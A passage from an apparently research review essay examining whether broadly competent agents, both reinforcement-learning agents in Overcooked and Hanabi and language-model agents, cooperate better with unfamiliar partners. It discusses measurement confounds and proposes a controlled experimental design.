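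A formal argument also supports treating general competence and cooperation with strangers as one ability. Knott and colleagues point out that an agent can treat a partner with a fixed policy as part of its environment, with that policy as a hidden variable. An unfamiliar partner is then a kind of unfamiliar environment, so cooperating with strangers is a form of general competence.

That is correct, but state coverage isn't sufficient, because the agent cannot see its partner's policy. When two agents meet head-on in a corridor, the state looks the same whether the partner always keeps left or always keeps right, but the correct action differs. More practice in that state helps only if the agent also learns to find out which kind of partner it has, or to act safely when it doesn't know.

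Coping with unfamiliar states is therefore part of working with strangers, but it is best measured separately from coordination. Researchers could do this by replacing the stranger with a copy of the agent at a random point in the game. Suppose the agent normally earns 10 points per 20 steps with its copy and 5 with the stranger. If it still earns only about 5 after the swap, the unfamiliar state is probably the cause. If it returns to 10, the problem is how the agent and the stranger play together.

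A better test of the claim about generality could use the same distinction. Most of the evidence for broad training comes from the original Overcooked levels, where better coverage alone removes much of the gap. Gessler and colleagues propose generating many OvercookedV2 levels automatically and testing agents with new partners on new levels. If agents trained on many levels worked out a new partner's signals better than agents trained on one, the difference would be hard to explain by familiarity with more levels.

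## What could make the link look real when it is not?

Better state coverage, the confound that Gessler and colleagues studied, at least makes agents more useful to the people and programs they work with. Other confounds can make general competence and cooperation look linked even if general agents are no better with strangers than narrow ones. Some come from how researchers score a team, and others from which agents, partners and levels they compare.

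### Solo skill in the team's return

In a cooperative game, the whole team shares one return, so an agent can raise it without cooperating. In an invented example, agents A and B each spend an episode in an open kitchen with the same unfamiliar partner. Both get in the partner's way equally often, so each team loses two soups worth 20 points each.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Soups the agent makes alone | 8 | 4 |
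| Soups the partner makes alone | 4 | 4 |
| Soups lost to interference | 2 | 2 |
| Soups the team makes | 10 | 6 |
| Team's return | 200 | 120 |

A is only the faster cook, but its 80-point lead makes it look like the better cooperator. If A also happened to be the more general agent, a researcher would conclude that generality improves cooperation.

The usual corrections don't solve this. Suppose two copies of the same agent never interfere with each other, and A earns 320 points in self-play while B earns 160. With the unfamiliar partner, A earns 200 and B earns 120, so the gap between self-play and cross-play is 120 for A and 40 for B. B now looks better, but only because A's new partner is much slower than A's own copy. Best-response proximity, which divides each team's score by the score the partner earns with its best response, favours A again. If that best response makes eight soups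 alone and never interferes, its team earns 240 points, so A scores 0.83 and B scores 0.50.

A fairer measure compares the team with its two members working separately:

interference = S(c, –, m) + S(–, p, m) − S(c, p, m)

A dash means the other player is absent. The formula gives 160 + 80 − 200 = 40 for A and 80 + 80 − 120 = 40 for B, both correct. It only makes sense on levels where one player can do the whole job and two players don't run short of pots.

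Real agents show the same problem. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) counted how often one player's action made a teammate's later action possible, such as leaving an onion on a counter for the teammate to collect. They called such a pair constructive if the object contributed to the goal and the players did not simply pass it back and forth. On Counter Circuit, agents trained with Hidden-Utility Self-Play and agents trained with COLE, a method that uses an evolving partner population, both earned 120 points in self-play. But the COLE agents averaged 10.23 constructive pairs, while the Hidden-Utility agents averaged 1.82.

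Biswas and colleagues also recruited 36 students to play with the agents. The team's return correlated with the number of constructive pairs at 0.81 on Forced Coordination, but only at 0.19 on Counter Circuit, where one cook can make soup alone. The correlation on Forced Coordination is high partly because a team there cannot deliver anything without handovers.

In another test on Counter Circuit, a scripted partner kept putting onions on the central counter for the agent to use. COLE agents ignored 89% of these onions, yet their teams earned 36 points. Agents from Maximum Entropy Population training ignored 76%, and their teams earned 43 points. Agents from the other two methods ignored every onion and earned nothing. Counting handovers is also an imperfect measure, because two cooks who work separately and skilfully avoid each other would score zero. But the results show that two teams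 with the same return can work together in very different ways.

This confound affects any study that reports raw returns on levels where one player can make soup alone, as is possible in most of the standard kitchens. One safeguard is to use a task in which the best policy depends on who the partner is. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* set this condition for its own experiments. Another is to use a task that neither player can finish alone, such as the landing game of Simmons and colleagues. Even in a task like that, an agent that is better at its own half of the job will raise the score with almost any partner, so researchers still need to measure individual skill.

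### Floors, ceilings and weak partners

A floor effect occurs when most agents score near zero. One or two agents that can cook a little will then score highest with both copies of themselves and strangers, and the correlation will reflect the difference between some skill and none. The original comparison in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* had this problem. Researchers can avoid it by setting a minimum score in advance, as Wolski and colleagues did when they discarded every version of their program that averaged under 5 points in self-play. If the minimum is very high, however, the remaining agents might be too similar for any link to show.

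Ceiling effects are a less obvious source of a false link. On an easy level, every agent that can cook reaches about the same score with any partner, and only agents that can't cook do badly. Competence then predicts the score with strangers almost perfectly, but the scores don't show whether the competent agents can coordinate. *ZSC-Eval* added harder levels because some of the standard ones barely separated the training methods. On one new level, players have to pass ingredients in both directions, and on another they have to share a corridor and a few spare counters. The methods differed more on these levels. The benefit of a larger training population became clear only on levels with several recipes, so a study confined to the older levels could have missed it.

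A weak partner can also limit the team's score. Suppose three agents could make ten, five and one soups, but their partner hands over only enough onions for three. Their teams make three, three and one. The two better agents look equally good, and the third agent's lower score makes competence appear to predict cooperation. Dividing each score by that of the best response to the same partner makes results with different partners comparable, but it can't recover the difference between the first two agents. In an open kitchen, a weak partner limits the score much less because the agent can do nearly all the work itself, so the score mostly measures solo skill.

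Both problems can affect studies that test with half-trained partners, such as the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge. The simplest check is to report results separately by the partners' skill, as *ZSC-Eval* did by splitting its partners at the median self-play score.

### Training time, networks and settings

Some features of training, perhaps including its length, can make an agent better both in new kitchens and with strangers. Jha and colleagues' agents trained more than seven times as long as those in the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge. A researcher who combined the two groups could not tell whether differences in cooperation came from generality or from longer training. McKee and colleagues instead trained every agent until its reward levelled off. This gives each agent time to finish learning, but agents with more levels to learn may also train for longer.

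The type of network can affect both abilities too. PAIRED's agents, for example, could cook a little in new kitchens only with the mixture-of-experts network. In Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues found that for agents trained from separate seeds to play together, those without memory needed a much larger bonus for random behaviour than those with memory. They suggest that an agent that can use only its latest observation has to rely on very specialised signals.

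The size of that bonus alone can greatly change cross-play. The table shows Forkel and colleagues' results for agents that had the same network and always took their highest-ranked action at test time.

| Hanabi game | Size of bonus | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players | 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| Two players | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| Four players | 0.01 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| Four players | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 |

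The agents with the larger bonus had not practised a wider range of tasks. If researchers happened to give broad agents a larger bonus than narrow ones, they could mistakenly attribute the whole improvement to generality. Forkel and colleagues note that earlier work in Overcooked used bonuses between 0.005 and 0.1, but they found that cross-play could keep improving as the bonus rose to 0.5. Narrow self-play agents may therefore be better partners than published comparisons suggest.

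To rule out these causes, researchers can keep the network, settings and number of training steps the same for broad and narrow agents. If the two groups need different settings, researchers should search equally thoroughly for good settings for each group, using partners that do not appear in the final test.

### Seeds that agree by luck

Agents trained from different seeds can score very well in cross-play because they happened to learn the same convention. In the corridor example, suppose each training run is equally likely to produce an agent that keeps left or one that keeps right. The chance that all *n* runs agree is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is one in four for three runs and one in 32 for six.

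Partial agreement is much more common. The true cross-play score in this example is 0.5, but six seeds that split three and three would score 0.40, and six that split five and one would score 0.67. A split at least as uneven as five and one occurs more than a fifth of the time, so two methods that are equally bad with strangers can appear quite different.

The number of pairs makes such results look more certain than they are. Six seeds form 15 pairs, but each seed appears in five of them, so the 15 scores are not independent. Forkel and colleagues show that the usual formula still gives a sound average but can give the wrong margin of error. They recommend using each seed in only one pair, which leaves three independent results from six seeds in a two-player game. That takes a lot of computing, so they used the usual formula for their own main Hanabi results.

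Wolski and colleagues followed the stricter procedure. They also observed that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several values, so a small sample can miss a whole cluster. In one version of their program, three of the eight seeds were noticeably weak. If every seed had played every other, 18 of the 28 pairs would have included at least one weak agent.

Using more seeds reduces the role of luck, and testing every pair of agents reveals any clusters. Neither helps if a method reliably trains agents from every seed to follow the same convention, but other partners do not share it. Testing the agents with partners trained by other methods, as Jha and colleagues did, can reveal this.

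### Test levels close to the training levels

An agent that has trained in near copies of a test kitchen will tend to do well there, both with a copy of itself and with strangers. If researchers count that kitchen as new, they will mistake familiarity for general competence. Cross-Environment Cooperation may have this problem because its training kitchens reuse walls from the test kitchens. The method of Zhang and colleagues may have it too, since they used the same kitchen generator.

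Training levels can be numerous without being varied. McKee and colleagues point out that their levels may differ in ways that have no effect on the agent. An agent would learn little more from ten thousand kitchens that differ only in the position of an unused counter than it would from one kitchen.

Holding out entire floor plans is a better test, and using kitchens from a second generator written by another group would be better still. Researchers could also count the squares that differ between each test kitchen and the most similar training kitchen, allowing for rotations and reflections. If scores fall sharply as that number rises, the agent's competence depends on familiar layouts.

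### A few methods with several seeds each

A correlation can also come entirely from differences between training methods. This invented example has three methods with four seeds each. In each cell, the first number is the agent's score on held-out levels with a copy of itself, and the second is its score with unfamiliar partners.

| Method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Correlation within the method |
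|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15, 25 | 15, 35 | 25, 25 | 25, 35 | 0 |
| B | 35, 45 | 35, 55 | 45, 45 | 45, 55 | 0 |
| C | 55, 65 | 55, 75 | 65, 65 | 65, 75 | 0 |

Let *x* be the held-out score, with an average of 40, and *y* the score with strangers, with an average of 50. The correlation over all 12 agents is

r = Σ(x − 40)(y − 50) / √[ Σ(x − 40)² · Σ(y − 50)² ] = 3,200 / √(3,500 · 3,500) = 0.91

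Within method A, the averages are 20 and 30, and the products in the numerator are 25, −25, −25 and 25. These products add up to zero, as they do for B and C. Within each method, then, knowing which agents are more competent doesn't help predict which are better with strangers.

The correlation comes from differences between three method averages. If competence and cooperation were unrelated, the three methods would still rank in the same order on both one time in six. The probability of getting a correlation this strong by chance is below one in 10,000 only if the 12 agents are treated as independent. The methods may also differ in other ways. For example, method C may have the largest network, which could explain its scores on both measures.

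The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. McKee and colleagues guarded against it by calculating the gap between training and test levels directly rather than inferring it from the two averages. The original claim about generality was vulnerable to this fallacy because it rested on four training algorithms. Combining groups can also hide a positive link, as it did with the rule-based and Rainbow agents in Hanabi.

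Researchers can check for this by calculating the correlation separately for each method. With only four or five seeds, each correlation will be very uncertain, so the check requires larger samples than most studies have used.

### A design that would isolate the effect

An experiment that addresses all these confounds is feasible with current tools. It could work as follows:

1. Train agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 kitchens, using two training methods and ten seeds for each combination. That makes 100 agents. Keep the network and settings the same within each method, and give every agent 3 billion steps.
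2. Include the test kitchen in every training set, so that no agent is new to it. Repeat the experiment with other test kitchens.
3. Measure general competence by letting each agent cook alone in new kitchens with different floor plans. Measure its solo skill in the test kitchen in the same way.
4. Build test partners that cook equally well but follow incompatible conventions, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise. Make them with a method that none of the tested agents used.
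5. Divide each team's return by the return of that partner's best response.

Agents that have always trained with a partner may fail when tested alone simply because they have never been in a kitchen without another cook, so all agents should spend the same small share of their training alone. Fixed training time also gives agents unequal practice in the test kitchen. With episodes of 400 steps, an agent trained in one kitchen plays 7.5 million episodes there, while an agent trained in 10,000 kitchens averages 750 in each. The design therefore measures solo skill in the test kitchen separately.

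The analysis would then fit a regression, which estimates how much the result changes with each factor while the others stay the same:

y = β₀ + β₁G + β₂K + method + seed + partner + error

Here *y* is the score relative to the best response, G is general competence and K is solo skill in the test kitchen. The method term gives each training method its own average, so the regression compares only agents trained with the same method. In the example with 12 agents, adding this term would change the estimated effect of competence from 0.91 to 0.

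The seed term accounts for the correlation between one agent's scores with different partners. It should be a random effect, which treats the seeds as a sample from many possible runs. A separate fixed average for each trained agent would absorb the effect of G, since each agent has only one value of G. The partner term likewise accounts for partners that are unusually easy or hard to work with.

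β₁ measures the link between general competence and cooperation. Suppose all the scores run from 0 to 1 and β₁ is 0.3. If two agents cook equally well alone in the test kitchen but one is 0.1 more competent in new kitchens, that agent gets 0.03 closer to the best response. In the first invented example, A's advantage would show up in β₂ instead.

Because the partners are equally skilled, an agent that scores well with clockwise partners and badly with anticlockwise ones probably has a fixed convention, while one that adapts should score about equally well with both. Replacing the unfamiliar partner with a copy of the agent partway through some episodes would help to distinguish clashing conventions from failures in unfamiliar states.

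The compute required is moderate. Zhang and colleagues report about 30,000 steps per second on one graphics processor, so 3 billion steps take roughly 28 hours. Training 100 agents would take about six days on 20 of these processors. Training the test partners and their best responses would take additional time.

### Which studies meet the conditions

The table compares five existing studies with this design.

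| Condition | McKee and colleagues | Jha and colleagues | *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* | Zhang and colleagues | *ZSC-Eval* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed training compute | No, until rewards levelled off | Yes, 3 billion steps | Partly, equal steps but extra networks for PAIRED | No, extra training for partners | No, partner populations of different sizes |
| Varied number of training levels | Yes, 1 to 10,000 | Partly, one kitchen or the full generator | No, varied how levels were chosen | Partly, one kitchen or the full generator | No |
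| Competence measured without a partner | No | No | No | No | No |
| Equally skilled partners with different conventions | No | No | No, mixed skill | No | Partly, varied best responses but mixed skill |
| Scores relative to the best response | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Regression grouped by method and seed | No, analysis of variance | No | No | No | No |

None of the five studies fully meets more than one condition, and none measures competence without a partner. This limits how well their results can show that general competence itself improves cooperation. It is not a criticism of their conclusions about training methods, since most of the studies had other aims.

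McKee and colleagues come closest to the right choice of agents, because they varied the number of kitchens the agents trained on while keeping the learning method the same. An easy first step would be to reanalyse their 50 Overcooked runs individually. This could show whether, among agents trained on the same number of kitchens, those that did better in new kitchens also did better with partners from other runs.

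## Do language-model agents cooperate better with strangers?

A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and reinforcement learning is only a later part of its training. Such a model is competent at far more tasks than any agent trained on one game, so it allows a broader test of the claim. It also starts with an advantage because human text already contains shared conventions, whereas an Overcooked agent begins as a random network and has to develop every habit by itself. Even the generalist Hanabi agent, which reads its game as text, learned to play entirely through self-play. Two language models may therefore agree simply because they learned from similar text.

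Researchers use language models as players in two ways. A text agent reads the rules and the history of the game, then names its next action. A code agent writes a program before the game starts, and the program plays without further help from the model. In both cases the model's weights stay fixed.

### Nine small games

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested both kinds of agent on nine games that need little planning. In Cat & Dog, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob, who is behind a wall, has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal for free by turning on a light or leaving it off. She can also remove the wall, which costs 5 points but lets Bob see the animal, for a certain total of 5. (Either player can instead end the game for a point or less.)

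Nothing in the game determines whether "on" means cat or dog. If *p* is the chance that Bob reads the signal as Alice intends, signalling earns on average

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This exceeds 5 only if *p* is above 0.75. With a stranger who is equally likely to use either code, signalling earns 0, so Alice should remove the wall.

The researchers told the agents to aim for high scores with independent partners. They paired programs from separate runs of the same model, and also programs from different models. To save money, they tested text agents mostly with copies of the same model. A game counted as a failure if the reward was at or below a set threshold, such as 0 in Cat & Dog. The table gives the failure rates.

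| Game | What the players must settle | GPT-5.2, text | Grok 4.1 Fast, text | Code, same model | Code, different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | Whether to rely on an arbitrary signal | 9% | 53% | 37% | 51% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | A code, over ten rounds | 16% | 4% | 13% | 39% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, scrambled signals | A code, when Alice cannot see what Bob sees | 14% | 8% | 32% | 28% |
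| Tiny Hanabi | The single best code | 10% | 23% | 22% | 31% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | One of two equal codes, or a safe option | 20% | 21% | 3% | 3% |
| Brittle Bridge | Who crosses first | 10% | 14% | 10% | 18% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Who gives way | 2% | 0% | 20% | 17% |
| Matrix Game | One of many equally good choices | 22% | 34% | 7% | 7% |
| Permuted Levers | The same lever, over ten rounds | 2% | 2% | 10% | 12% |

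Unfamiliar states probably didn't cause these failures, because the games are tiny and the agents have the full rules. In one game of Cat & Dog, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and chose "on means cat", though it noted that neither code was inherently better. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "on means dog" as the natural reading.

Knowing who the partner was did not help either. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that it was playing with an identical copy, the share of games in which it removed the wall fell from about 75% to about 5%. It turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light.

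Human text helps when a game has an intuitive answer. Hayler and colleagues used the card game from Ma and colleagues' experiment, in which one player hints at a target card by showing another card. Most of the reinforcement-learning agents in that experiment did no better than chance with strangers. Four language models, playing as text agents with one another, won every game in three of the four test situations and 92% in the hardest. But words can also mislead. In another game, players could match by choosing either a lever worth slightly more than the rest or one labelled with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro's reliably chose the more valuable lever.

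### Does more reasoning help?

Hayler and colleagues varied how much text the models could generate while reasoning about Cat & Dog. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 at low effort to 0.9 at high effort, because longer reasoning more often led it to assume a shared code that did not exist. Grok 4.1 Fast's score also fell, but by less than the margin of error.

Newer models improved with more effort, but by very different amounts. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low effort but removed it 74% of the time at high effort. Grok 4.5 rose from 26% to 49%, and GPT-5.6 Sol only from 6% to 11%, well below the older GPT-5.2. The small open model Qwen3-14B almost always removed the wall, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking always turned on the light. A model's strength at other tasks therefore predicts poorly how it will play this game.

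A few sentences of shared advice had a much larger effect. The researchers added a rule to the prompt telling the models not to rely on any signal that an equivalent signal could replace. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast then scored exactly 5 in every game of Cat & Dog. The models had already been able to carry out the safe plan but had not recognised when they needed it. The rule was too cautious for the ten-round game, where partners have time to establish a code. Grok's score fell from 96 to 50 and GPT-5.2's from 83 to 50, because both gave up points to reveal the answer every round.

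### Programs that play with strangers

Chirra and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion. They gave each model two hours to write a program that would score highly with independently written partners. The model had the game's rules and tools for writing and running programs, but it could test its programs only in games it ran itself. It had no access to other runs, the internet or the game's source code. Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes wrote its own alternative partners to check that its program could cope with them.

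The table averages the published scores over the six OvercookedV2 levels, where players have to share hidden information about recipes.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, ordinary self-play | 171 | −17 | Over 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89 | 66 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 109 | 92 | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 139 | 118 | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 147 | 118 | 20% |
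| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 161 | 132 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 178 | 156 | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 181 | 159 | 12% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 | 5% |

Among the nine language models, the rank correlation between self-play and cross-play scores is 0.98. The strongest models also lose a smaller share of their score with strangers, which a difference in cooking skill alone would not produce. The claim about generality predicts this pattern. The ordinary reinforcement-learning agents do not fit it, since they match the best models in self-play but score below zero in cross-play.

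In a second experiment, Chirra and colleagues told some of the models to maximise their self-play score instead. The more capable models again scored higher in self-play, but this time they had larger gaps between self-play and cross-play. A more capable model could write either a program that worked better with strangers or one more specialised for playing with its own copy, and the instructions determined which it wrote.

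### From written conventions to play

Human Hanabi players often agree on conventions before a game. One popular set, H-group Level 1, specifies which card a hint refers to and whether the player should play it or keep it. Suppose the red, green and blue stacks have reached 3, yellow has reached 4 and purple 2. If a hint marks one card as a 4 and the player reads it as an instruction to play that card, the card must be a red, green or blue 4. A program can apply such a rule by listing the possible cards after every hint and removing those the convention excludes.

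In some runs, Chirra and colleagues gave the programs the written conventions with worked examples. They then tested the programs with bots trained on records of human games and with the Will-Hanabi bot, which Hanabi players programmed to follow H-group conventions.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with a large bonus for randomness | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
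| Off-Belief Learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions supplied | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Hybrid, using GPT-6 Astra's programs | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

(Off-Belief Learning trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random.)

The first row shows the method that Forkel and colleagues found so effective across seeds. Its agents cooperate almost perfectly with each other but earn about 4 points with a bot that plays by human conventions. Claude Fable 5.1 scores lower in self-play but more than three times as high with that bot, even when it isn't given the written conventions. It probably drew on its training data, since the four models the researchers questioned earned 83% to 89% of the available marks for recalling H-group rules.

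Having conventions in writing does not ensure that a model can use them. GPT-5.6 Luna's cross-play score fell from 13.2 to 0.9 when it received the written conventions. Stronger models could apply even a complicated move called the finesse, in which a hint to one player signals that the player before them should play an unidentified card. In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra's programs completed 32% of the available finesses with the conventions and none without them.

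The hybrid combines these programs with reinforcement learning. A neural network trains in self-play, with a penalty for giving a low probability to the action that the program would choose:

loss = L_self-play − λ · E[ log π(a_program | history) ]

Here π is the network's policy, and λ is the weight of the penalty, set to 0.2. The program steers the network towards human conventions, and the network learns through self-play to use long histories that are hard to handle in code. The hybrid scored higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than the bot does with a copy of itself (21.1).

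### Why the two verdicts differ

The code agents that Hayler and colleagues tested used older models, such as GPT-5.2, and wrote each program in a single pass. Chirra and colleagues compared single-pass programs with revised ones on the OvercookedV2 levels. In cross-play, programs from GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 96 points without revision and 159 with it. Revision helped programs from GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, much less, with averages of 152 and 170.

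The games also differ in how much feedback they give. Cat & Dog allows one signal and one guess, so a pair that disagrees cannot recover. An OvercookedV2 episode includes many deliveries, and partners can see from each one whether they have understood each other. GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both papers, nearly always gambled on a signal as a text agent in Cat & Dog, while its revised OvercookedV2 programs lost only 12% of their score with strangers. But feedback helps only agents that use it, and older models' programs still failed 39% of the time across models in the ten-round game.

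The two conclusions are therefore compatible. Chirra and colleagues did not test their coding agents on the small games, so it is unknown whether revised programs from the newest models would remove the wall.

### The same models alone and in pairs

Hayler and colleagues and Chirra and colleagues both compare one pair with another. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs with single models. It tested 32 models on small mazes. Each model worked alone with the whole map, then alone with the map split over two incomplete copies, and finally with a copy of itself. In the paired test, each partner saw half the map, and the two had to agree on every move by talking. The score is the share of the route completed, so a pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route earns 0.75.

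About half the models solved nearly every maze alone with the full map, but almost all did reliably worse in pairs than alone. Solo and joint scores were only loosely related. Larger models and those trained to reason at length tended to do better together, but Grok-3-mini outscored the larger Grok-3. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1-mini could both solve the mazes alone but had very different joint scores. One reason was that o3 defined a coordinate system in its opening message and GPT-4.1-mini did not. When the two were paired, they scored 0.77 if o3 sent the first message and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did.

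These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But *CooperBench* (2026) found the same kind of gap in programming. Every model it tested succeeded less often when two agents shared a pair of tasks than when one agent did both. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

Copies of one model also lose points when they have to share information, so a pair's lower score is not specifically a problem with strangers. Competence may still help an agent decide when to use its partner. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) paired four models with people in shared mazes and let the model choose which of them moved. Three models solved at least 98% of mazes alone. They gave the person the first move about 80% of the time when the person was closer to the goal, and almost never otherwise. The fourth model solved 22% alone and showed no such pattern. The evidence is thin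 because the only human players were four of the paper's authors. Solo skill is also a confound, since a model that cannot find a route cannot tell who has the shorter one.

### What carries over to reinforcement-learning agents

The experiment with two sets of instructions is the most relevant to reinforcement learning because one set made the self-play score the goal, as ordinary self-play training does. Under those instructions, the more capable language models had larger gaps. If the same holds for reinforcement-learning agents, greater competence will not make them better partners unless something in their training, such as varied levels or partners, discourages private conventions. Cat & Dog also shows that even an agent with a very broad range of skills can make an arbitrary choice and expect a stranger to share it.

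The evidence cannot show that breadth itself improves cooperation, because none of these studies varied only the range of tasks a model can do. Stronger language models also differ from weaker ones in size, data and programming skill. Models from different companies are not fully independent strangers either, since they have learned from much of the same human writing, just as the simulated cars all started from one imitation policy. An agent that has practised in ten thousand kitchens has no such common source, so its cross-play scores could be far lower even if it were equally general. The hybrid Hanabi agent learned human conventions through reinforcement learning, but it got them from a program based on written rules and practised only one game.
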